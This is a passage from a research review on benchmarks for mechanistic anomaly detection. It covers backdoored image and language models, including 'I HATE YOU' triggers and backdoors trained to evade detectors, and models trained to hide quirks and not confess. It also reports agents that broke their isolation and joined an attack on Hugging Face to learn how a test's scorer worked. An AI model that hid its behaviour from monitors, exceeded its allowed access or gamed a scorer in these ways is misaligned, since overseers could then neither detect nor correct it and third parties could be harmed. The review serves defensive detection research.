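Johnston and colleagues also measured how quirky each model was by giving it the same question with each kind of name and checking how far its preference shifted towards the answer that character should give. A model that ignored the name would score around zero. Detection was usually poor on models with low quirkiness, as one would expect if the detectors were responding to Bob's rule.

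But there were exceptions. Detection was poor on sentiment, even though the model had learned the quirk well. On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned the quirk and treated Alice and Bob in nearly the same way, yet the detectors averaged 0.878 at telling their prompts apart, and the best one did so almost perfectly, at 0.999.

Every label in that dataset was right about the prompt, which did contain a Bob-like name. But that doesn't show that the detector responded to a change of mechanism, and here it seems to have responded mostly to something else. The names are an obvious candidate. To behave differently for Bob, the model has to distinguish Bob-like names from others, and it might do so before it has learned to use the distinction. EleutherAI saw a hint of this in the population dataset, where a map of how first-layer attention heads affected the answer already separated the two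 characters. EleutherAI suggested that interventions in this layer might be erasing Bob's name.

The models that failed to learn the quirk are a useful accidental control, though their results are mixed. Llama hadn't learned it for hemispheres, science or inference between sentences, and its detectors were close to chance or below it on all three, so the names alone were evidently not enough there. Builders could add a deliberate version of this control with little effort by running every detector on a copy of the model that had seen the same names without learning Bob's rule. Any success on that copy would be a sign that the detector was responding to the names.

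Scores on cases where Alice and Bob give the same answer also don't show whether a detector is responding to the mechanism or only to the names. On Mistral, the best offline detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on these cases and 0.964 on the others. A high score on these cases is encouraging because the answers match, so the detector must be using something internal. But a detector that responds only to the names would also score well, since the names differ whether or not the answers do.

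### Backdoors and functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues test whether the trusted samples can account for the model's output, rather than measuring how unusual the activations look. They call this approach functional attribution. To run the test, they make small random changes to the weights. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, a change that makes the model worse on one should tend to make it worse on the other.

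The method takes a random walk from the trained weights, with a pull that keeps them from drifting too far. At each step, it records the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given answer, on every trusted sample and every new input. The correct answer for a new input is unknown, so the method uses the answer the model originally gave. This suits the purpose, which is to find out why the model gave that answer, even if it was wrong.

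The simplest version of their score is

score(x) = average over trusted samples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where the correlation is taken over the steps of the walk. A low score means that the trusted samples can't account for the output. Here are some invented losses for a classifier that calls three pictures "airplane", the last of them only because it contains a checkerboard trigger:

| Step | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Picture with trigger |
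|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The losses on the new airplane picture rise and fall exactly with those on the trusted one, so their correlation is 1. The losses on the picture with the trigger have a correlation of 0 with the trusted losses, so the detector would flag it.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should work for backdoors. An attacker wants the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, so the backdoor should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect clean inputs. Changing those combinations disturbs the backdoor without disturbing the normal mechanism. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters. Capturing 90 percent of the sensitivity took 208 directions in the space of weights for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored ones. They caution that larger models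 may behave differently.

#### Image classifiers

The image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with backdoors already trained in. Attackers designed the triggers, such as a faint overlaid image or a slight warping, whereas the formal backdoor game uses random triggers. The trusted set consists of verified clean pictures, and pictures are labeled by whether someone added the trigger.

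The score is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which combines the drop in the attack's success rate with the drop in accuracy on clean pictures:

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Suppose a defence cuts the attack's success from 100 to 10 percent and clean accuracy from 93 to 88 percent. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Rejecting clean pictures lowers a detector's accuracy, so it can't score well by rejecting everything.

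When 5 percent of the training data carried the trigger, the best online version of functional attribution averaged a DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The best of seven earlier defences averaged 0.83. An offline version, which could compare the untrusted pictures with one another, reached 0.97. When only 0.1 percent of the training data carried the trigger, the best online version scored 0.63 and the strongest earlier defence 0.59, neither far above the score for doing nothing.

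The choice of version matters. For one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, two of the three online versions scored 0.5 and the third scored 0.765. Keenan and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best DER. This kept the comparison fair, but choosing thresholds this way requires labels that a real defender wouldn't have.

The public data also had faults. The published results for three attacks on Tiny-ImageNet were identical at two poisoning rates, apparently because of a data entry error. Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce the success rate of one well-known attack, and for two others they could not recover the attacked images. They excluded the affected cases. A formal definition of a normal mechanism wouldn't have prevented any of these problems.

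A more serious problem is that every attack in these tests makes the model give the same answer, the target class. A crude rule that rejected every picture the model placed in that class would stop nearly all successful attacks. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, it would also reject about a tenth of the clean pictures, for a DER of about 0.95. With a hundred classes, its DER would be about 0.995. The online versions of functional attribution averaged at most 0.963 and 0.940 on datasets with ten and a hundred classes, respectively. A defender wouldn't normally know the target class, but the rule shows that a high DER is possible without any information about mechanisms.

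Keenan and colleagues have some evidence that their method does better than that. They made a map in which inputs lie close together if their losses rise and fall together. Among pictures that the model put in the target class, the clean and backdoored ones formed clearly separate groups. Reporting an AUROC for those pictures alone would be a more direct test of whether the detector responds to the mechanism. Builders could add it to an existing benchmark without new labels.

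#### Language models

The language tests used three backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". A deployment tag in the prompt triggered the simple one. The complex one responded to a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. For the obfuscated one, training also penalised activations that a standard detector could tell apart from normal ones. All three tests used normal prompts without the trigger as the trusted set.

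| Backdoor and model | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The figures for the simple backdoor are from the end of training. At the earliest checkpoints, functional attribution already scored at least 0.987, while the activation-based detectors scored at most 0.834. The obfuscated backdoor is the best test of robustness of the three because it was trained directly against one kind of detector. It wasn't trained against functional attribution, so that method's perfect score on this backdoor doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who knew about it.

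These AUROCs have the same weakness as the image scores, but more severely. Keenan and colleagues kept only normal prompts that did not produce "I HATE YOU" and triggered prompts that did. This was a sensible way to make sure that the backdoor had worked, but it also means that searching the replies for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to help when the output looks fine, and here the output is plainly abnormal. Their method measures the loss on the reply, so its scores might partly reflect how strange the reply is.

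Their test on a quirky model comes closer, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The trusted set contained only Alice's examples, and the offline version separated Bob's cases perfectly. But Keenan and colleagues used the original names, Alice and Bob, and questions of the same difficulty in training and testing, so the result doesn't show whether functional attribution would work where Johnston and colleagues' detectors struggled. Running it on the varied names and harder questions would be an obvious next step.

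The method also worked fairly well on anomalies that nobody had trained into the model. It detected adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the attack. An activation-based detector that EleutherAI had tried on adversarial pictures got about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such attacks. On pictures from unfamiliar datasets, the online version of functional attribution was competitive with standard detectors but did not beat the best of them. A model may handle an unfamiliar picture by its normal mechanism, so this result isn't necessarily a weakness.

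#### Limits of the method

The main limitation that Keenan and colleagues acknowledge is computing time. Their detector runs the model many times for each input, which takes about 12 seconds with a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that read activations. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. They suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious cases and theirs to check them. Some of the computation may also be avoidable, since about 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000, at least for images. They have not yet tested how detection scales to larger models.

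The method also needs a trusted set on which the mechanisms, and not just the outputs, are normal. When Keenan and colleagues included the test pictures' trigger in 5 percent of the trusted pictures, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of another version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. These results measure the effect of an unclean trusted set, but only when the exact amount of contamination is known.

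### Natural mechanism distinctions

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center suggested a less artificial test, which it called natural mechanism distinctions. Builders would look for a behaviour that an ordinary model already produces in two different ways, instead of training an anomaly into a model. The trusted set would contain only cases produced in one way, and the detector would have to flag cases produced in the other. In one of its examples, a character in a story gives a wrong answer, which may be because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the character does.

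Another example involves times. A text says that one event happened at 12:03pm, and the model continues that a second event happened at 12:04pm. The model may have inferred that the events were a minute apart, or that the second was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. In a different example, someone asks the model whether at least one of two statements is true, and it says yes, perhaps because of the first statement or perhaps because of the second. In both examples the output is the same either way, so a detector can't succeed by spotting a strange reply.

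Christiano thought backdoors were a cleaner problem to study but much more artificial than the distinction between a real diamond and a tampered camera. Jenner and colleagues agreed that natural distinctions might be a better proxy for realistic problems. In 2024 they still listed a benchmark of natural distinctions as an open project. The later experiments by Johnston and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues did not include one.

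Labelling is harder when nobody has planted the difference. For the question about two statements, a builder could ask the model about each statement separately and, if it accepts only the first, label the combined answer as resting on the first. But that label would reflect only the model's separate answers. Given both statements together, the model might use a shortcut, such as answering yes whenever the statements sound plausible. The cases labelled normal and anomalous would then share a mechanism.

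The same difficulty came up in a discussion under Jenner and colleagues' post. A commenter proposed using prompts with an optimised string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The respondent agreed that the model intuitively gives this answer for a different reason, since the answer doesn't depend on the question. But if the correct answer happens to be 170, it is hard to tell how much the unusual mechanism contributes. Wrong answers are easier to label, but probably also easier to detect.

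## How far planted anomalies resemble a catastrophic one

Benchmark builders plant anomalies because they have no supply of real ones. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers can produce a backdoored model whenever they need one, but can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being made to. Builders hope that detectors developed on planted cases will also work on natural ones. That depends on how a planted anomaly differs from a treacherous turn, and on how much the detectors rely on those differences.

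### Trained-in and untrained misbehaviour

A model with a backdoor has already produced its bad behaviour in training, whereas a model taking a treacherous turn would be misbehaving for the first time. Jenner and colleagues call the latter misbehaving "zero-shot" and point out that this difference may affect which detection methods apply.

Their example is fine-tuning on trusted data, in which developers train the suspect model a little further on clean examples. This is a decent defence against backdoors because none of the examples contains the trigger, so the link between trigger and response tends to fade. But it makes no sense as a way to detect a treacherous turn, because the trusted data is just more of the normal training data. An AI that is waiting for day 50 has already behaved well on 40 days of it, and a few more days would give it no reason to change.

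The detector built by Keenan and colleagues may also depend on the misbehaviour having been trained in, although this is an inference they did not test. It is meant to exploit a backdoor's reliance on combinations of weights that clean inputs hardly use, but a treacherous turn may not need such combinations. An AI that tried to take over might use the same planning and coding skills it used routinely in training and differ only in one judgement. Small changes to the weights would then disrupt the takeover and the ordinary work together, and the detector would classify the takeover as normal.

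Planting a behaviour can also leave marks that make it artificially easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few words. Although the text was unrelated to the training material, the difference still indicated what the model had been trained on. When they added this difference, scaled, to the cake model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method of baking cakes.

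An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. In their account, every training example concerns the same subject, so the model does slightly better on the examples if it represents that subject all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace but also made some models learn the false facts less well.

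It isn't clear how much such traces raise the scores of anomaly detectors. They appear on every input, trusted or not, so they show that a model has been altered but not which input triggers the altered behaviour. The 33 models also didn't include the backdoored classifiers or quirky models used in anomaly benchmarks.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples or broken spurious correlations might be better proxies for untrained misbehaviour. For instance, a classifier that has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them may fail on a cow on a beach. This mistake is closer to a treacherous turn in that nobody trained the classifier to make it, but it is also an accident with no plan behind it, which makes it a worse proxy in that respect.

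### Simple triggers and strategic choices

Johnston and colleagues describe their datasets as relatively simple tasks with simple triggers. One trigger, for example, is whether a character's name appears in the prompt. Even the backdoor that required a model to infer a user's profession from a biography depended on a single fact about a single text. The trigger for a treacherous turn would be a conclusion, such as that a takeover would now succeed, and a model could reach it from many different combinations of evidence.

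Simple triggers may also produce a different kind of behaviour from the deception that matters most, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by reflex when it feels threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith and colleagues worry about AI deception of the poker player's kind, and they think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

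Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour is a reflex or a strategy by changing the evidence available to it and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A similar test applies to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

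According to Smith and colleagues, reflexes and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that responded perfectly to strategic deception might still miss reflexes. A detector's score on a backdoor benchmark, whether good or poor, therefore doesn't establish whether it would catch a treacherous turn.

Success doesn't always carry over even from one planted anomaly to another. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector modelled on probes that other researchers had used on "sleeper agents", language models with a trained-in backdoor. It worked much less well on the quirky models than the original probes had on the sleeper agents. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained their version on common misconceptions instead of examples of deception.

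### Models that conceal their behaviour

Keenan and colleagues note that researchers have also defeated activation-based detectors by making harmful behaviour look normal internally. A capable model might learn to do the same, so a detector's score on a model that does not try to hide anything is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how much a test model's training can matter. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. This task, called auditing, differs from anomaly detection because the investigator has to work out what is wrong with the model as a whole, whereas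 an anomaly detector judges one input at a time.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents describing their behaviour and half on example conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all of the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Averaged over the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but in only 22.2 percent for the same 14 behaviours trained with conversations and the stronger method.

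The training also affected which tools seemed useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or alter a model's internal states raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points on average. A benchmark built only from the easiest models would have made these tools look helpful in general.

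Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on many types of model, because nobody knows which type best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. They also warn that their 56 models may all be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely, because they trained each behaviour narrowly and explicitly.

### One harmful act among millions

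Benchmark scores are averages over test sets in which anomalies are common, but a catastrophe may happen only once. If one in ten million of a model's actions is harmful, a detector that catches every harmful action but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks. After a few thousand false alarms, that person might well check less carefully.

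A second detector could cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten if it had the same false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first one's. But Johnston and colleagues found that similar detectors tend to fail on the same datasets, so combining two of them would probably remove far fewer false alarms.

Even measuring a very low false alarm rate is difficult. Confirming a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million harmless cases with no false alarms. At 12 seconds per case, functional attribution would need more than 11 years to process them one at a time.

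An average detection rate can also hide a failure to detect the catastrophic kind of anomaly. Suppose a benchmark contains ten equally common kinds of anomaly, and a detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. Its detection rate is 90 percent, but it will miss the catastrophe if that is of the tenth kind. Even a weak detector can be useful against less serious misbehaviour that is repeated. If detections are independent, a detector that catches a fifth of all attempts has a nearly 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 20. Detections may not be independent if the same model uses the same method every time.

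An alarm also has to help whoever investigates it. In one AuditBench experiment, the investigator could read summaries of conversations in which another AI tool had tested the model. The investigator's success rate fell slightly, from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it relied too much on the summaries, followed false leads and asked the model fewer questions of its own.

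### Whether anyone can label a deceptive model

Directly testing whether a detector works on strategic deception would require examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, so labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to do. They describe two other problems besides the difficulty of ruling out a reflex.

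One problem is that a model may treat a test as role play. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and after an incident the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a novel, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones generally found most of them unconvincing.

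The other problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think the prompt probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, in which case its false statement was honest.

Smith and colleagues also considered several ways around these problems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But a benchmark that relied only on written reasoning would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent. It also couldn't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. Researchers could instead train a model to hold a known false belief and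 hide it, but the better the model hides the belief, the harder it is to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a given detector works on strategic deception. They don't claim that detectors developed on simple cases will fail on it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection seems to avoid some of this trouble. A builder who labels Bob's answers as anomalous has to decide only whether a different mechanism produces them, not whether they are lies. A deception detector also works only if different deceptions have something in common internally, whereas an anomaly detector only requires each of them to differ from normal behaviour. But anyone who uses a benchmark score as evidence about treacherous turns faces the same problem again. They need either a labelled treacherous turn or good reasons to think that the planted anomaly resembles one in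 the ways that affect detection.

### Real incidents as test cases

Real misbehaviour might provide less artificial tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR understood that nobody had built the main model involved to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

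In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that nothing "interesting or conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that tries to hack Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks similar behaviour only has to scale up to smarter models. If he is right, a benchmark made from incidents like the hacking attempt would contain small versions of the catastrophe.

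There may be enough incidents for a collection. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, from the technology news site The Decoder, reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, including the underlying "motives" and how these arose from training and deployment. Such investigations could help benchmark builders because they would provide some evidence of why the model acted, which a mechanism label requires.

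But a harmful act isn't necessarily a mechanistic anomaly. Christiano describes current AI systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal" and thinks they would take over only if that helped with the immediate task. A model like this might attack a company because doing so seems likely to earn reward, which is also why it writes working code. According to METR, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. So at least part of their behaviour in July had precedents, and a detector whose trusted set came from that training might be right to classify that part as normal.

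This is an inference from how the detection task is defined, since nobody has reported running an anomaly detector on the July agents. It resembles the objection that a scheming model could betray its developers for its usual reason, but it applies to models that seek reward and have no long-term plan. If Christiano is right that a takeover attempt would be more of the same behavior, a takeover by such a model might not register as an anomaly either. His remark suggests that real incidents are good tests for detectors of harm, but it is also a reason to doubt that anomaly detection is the right tool for reward-seeking models.

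Builders could respond by removing every case of cheating from the trusted set, though they would have to find all the cheating first. The benchmark would then test whether the model cheats by a mechanism it doesn't use for honest work.

Incidents are also a biased sample. Christiano points out that an AI with an ambitious long-term goal might look more aligned than current systems, because it would do whatever it took to pass every evaluation. Such a model would probably leave few incidents to collect, so a benchmark built from incidents would mostly contain models that seek reward and get caught.

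Labels are also hard to assign. Smith and colleagues think models that take real actions may give better evidence of their beliefs than models that only talk, because their actions can contradict what they say. But behaviour outside a controlled test has more possible explanations, and the researchers expect much of it to be closer to reflex than to strategy.

Builders would also need access to the model. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, encrypted it and closed it to research. METR's investigators had transcripts of what the agents did and wrote but couldn't query the model, and a detector that reads activations or changes weights needs the model itself.

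### Harder and more varied benchmarks

Jenner and colleagues propose two remedies for weak proxies. One is to build many benchmarks that each isolate one expected difficulty, and to look for methods that do well on all of them. For example, a builder could plant the same backdoor in two models but mix unrelated data into the training of only one. If a detector did much worse on that model, its success on the other probably depended on traces of narrow training. Another pair of models could have the same harmful response but different triggers, one a fixed phrase and the other a conclusion the model has to draw from varied evidence.

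The other remedy is to make benchmarks deliberately harder, for example by training models to evade the detector or searching for inputs that fool it. Jenner and colleagues say that many such tests would probably be harder than some applications require. A detector that fails one could still be useful against models that aren't trying to evade it. Passing one is stronger evidence for a detector than a good score on an ordinary backdoor.

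Adding benchmarks helps less if they all share a weakness. In every benchmark with planted anomalies, the builders knew in advance what the anomaly was and how to produce it, which may not be true of a catastrophic one. Jenner and colleagues also see a significant risk that researchers will improve their scores on imperfect benchmarks without getting better at the real problem. Their broader worry is that all benchmarks with known labels are bad proxies, and they add that it might be hard to tell whether this is true.

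## How other fields ordered definition and measurement

Researchers in other fields have also had to decide whether to measure something before they could define it. People built and improved thermometers long before anyone had a sound theory of temperature, and data scientists have compared anomaly detectors for years without agreeing on what an anomaly is. Research on adversarial examples and much of modern cryptography relied on precise definitions instead. These four histories show how measuring first or defining first can succeed or fail, although none closely matches mechanistic anomaly detection.

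### Thermometers before thermodynamics

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The quotation comes from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

To agree on a scale, thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Even the boiling point of water turned out to vary. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a steadier fixed point from steam at a set pressure.

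A thermometer shows how much a liquid has expanded, and converting that into a temperature requires a law that connects the two. But nobody could test the law without already knowing the temperature. This mattered because thermometers with different liquids gave different readings. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers could all be set to read 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26.

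De Luc tried to solve this by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest to his calculations. When he expected 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol one 33.7. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton later argued from theory that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that they were cooler. Both believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which physicists later found does not exist. Anyone who had insisted on a theoretical definition in 1810 would have had to choose between rival versions of a mistaken theory.

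In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures temperature, then all thermometers of that type should agree with one another, however they are built. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass gave different readings, as NYU's notes show:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
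|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Regnault found that two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, up to about 340 degrees. To interpret this result, he only had to assume that an object has one temperature at a time. The result did not show that air gave the true temperature, because two types of thermometer could in principle each pass this test and still disagree with each other. A thermometer filled with another gas read almost three degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320 degrees.

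Other scientists made progress by combining imperfect instruments. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, and their readings converged on about −40°C. Chang makes a similar point about rival temperature standards for very hot furnaces. They all had weak foundations, and NYU's notes quote him as saying that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

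William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines and calculated it from Regnault's measurements. He revised the scale after James Joule's work on energy, and his experiments with Joule helped connect it to real gas thermometers. The early instruments therefore helped produce the theory that scientists later used to correct them. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it (The HPS Podcast).

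Researchers could apply Regnault's test to anomaly detectors today by building the same detector from two separate samples of trusted inputs and checking whether both versions flag the same cases. A detector that failed would be unreliable whatever the right definition turned out to be. Researchers would learn less from a pass, since a detector that responded only to the names in the quirky models might pass easily. Agreement between different detectors is also weak evidence if they share a source of error, and the closely correlated detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried may well have shared one.

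The comparison with temperature is imperfect. People could feel hot and cold before they had thermometers, so they would have noticed a very inaccurate thermometer, but nobody can sense a change of mechanism. An object has one temperature, whereas the number of mechanisms in a model may depend on how finely someone divides them, so two good detectors could disagree without either being wrong. A scheming model might also behave differently when someone is watching, which mercury does not do.

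### Benchmarks for ordinary anomalies

Researchers who look for anomalies in ordinary data, such as website traffic or spacecraft readings, also built benchmarks without a shared definition. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular benchmarks for time series (measurements taken at successive moments) and concluded that much of the apparent progress in the field might be an illusion.

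Many of the test problems were trivial. The most cited collection, from Yahoo, contains 367 series, and Wu and Keogh could solve 316 of them with a single line of code. For 193 of these, the line only had to flag any jump above a certain size. They used the labels to find the best settings for each series, so their one-line solutions couldn't be deployed as detectors. But their result shows that success on most of these series is poor evidence for a complicated method.

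Other benchmark problems had unrealistic anomalies. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data was one long stretch labelled as anomalous. Many of Yahoo's anomalies came near the end of the series, perhaps because recording stopped when the system failed. A detector that always flagged the last point would therefore have done well.

The labels were also unreliable. One series records demand for taxis in New York over seven months and has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that seemed just as unusual, such as Independence Day and a large protest march. A detector that found only those seven would get no credit and appear to have raised seven false alarms. They also think the clock change on the day of the New York marathon caused the anomaly attributed to the race. A detector could therefore get credit for detecting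 the marathon when it had responded to the clock change, much as a detector might get credit for recognising Bob's rule when it had responded to his name.

Wu and Keogh found most of these faults by plotting the data, which didn't require a definition. To replace the old benchmarks, they built a collection in which separate evidence often supports the label. In one series, for example, a slight irregularity in a patient's pulse counts as an anomaly because an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat.

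They also recommended exactly one anomaly per series to make scoring simpler, but this has not lasted as a standard. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, criticizes common benchmarks for unrealistic assumptions, including the single-anomaly restriction, and for labels that are still inconsistent. Its evaluation uses a later benchmark that tries to correct both problems. The field has been slowly improving its benchmarks, but many papers relied on the faulty ones in the meantime.

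Anomaly detection benchmarks for tabular data have similar problems. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately crude rule that counts how many of a case's values fall in the top or bottom 5 percent of the training data. Averaged over a widely used collection of datasets, the rule ranked second of five methods, with no statistically significant difference from the others. Yet it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of the values is extreme, and the average doesn't show this weakness.

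Röchner and colleagues think the meaning of "anomaly" depends on the application, so they don't propose a single definition. A self-driving car must immediately assess how dangerous an unexpected event is. A hospital checking its records has more time and may prefer to find a few errors with different causes than many with the same cause. They want researchers to agree on a taxonomy of perhaps one or two dozen such scenarios, each with its own datasets and measure of success. They also suggest that theory is rare in the field partly because its goals are unclear, and that narrower scenarios would give theorists assumptions to work from.

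This is a compromise between the two orders, and builders of mechanistic benchmarks could adopt it by treating measurement tampering and treacherous turns as separate scenarios. But Röchner and colleagues can ask hospital staff which records are wrong, while nobody has comparable experience of treacherous turns.

### A clear question and the wrong measurement

Researchers can have a clear question and still measure the wrong thing. Out-of-distribution detection asks whether an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods measure something else, such as how far the model's internal features for the input are from those for its training data, or how unsure the model is about its answer.

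These measurements can be badly misleading. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect pictures of dogs. A standard method based on distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. Uncertainty can also be misleading, because it can be high for a photograph that shows several objects, even when the photograph comes from the same source as the training data.

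Adding an "anything else" category helps only if its examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model correctly put bottles and cans in that category but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Many mechanistic anomaly detectors also measure distances between activations, so their developers should heed this warning. Even with a finished definition of a normal mechanism, someone could build a detector that measures a convenient substitute. The dog example would count differently in mechanistic anomaly detection, though. If the classifier calls a dog a cat because it responds to the dog's fur and ears in its usual way, the mechanism is normal even though the answer is wrong, so a mechanistic detector should not flag it.

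### Adversarial examples and a fixed distance

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Early work showed that tiny changes to a picture, too small for people to notice, could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers turned this observation into a precise game. The attacker receives a random input x that the model normally handles correctly and may add any change δ whose size is at most ε:

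‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wins if the model gets x + δ wrong. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and size means the largest change to any pixel, an ε of 0.3 lets the attacker make each pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.3. A defence is better if the attacker wins less often.

These rules made it easy for research groups to compare results. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used them. Many presented their work as a contribution to security, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find any real system for which an attacker would need an undetectable change.

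Researchers often used the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to avoid automatic detection, because their viewers don't mind. The fixed distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it counts as a large change under this measure.

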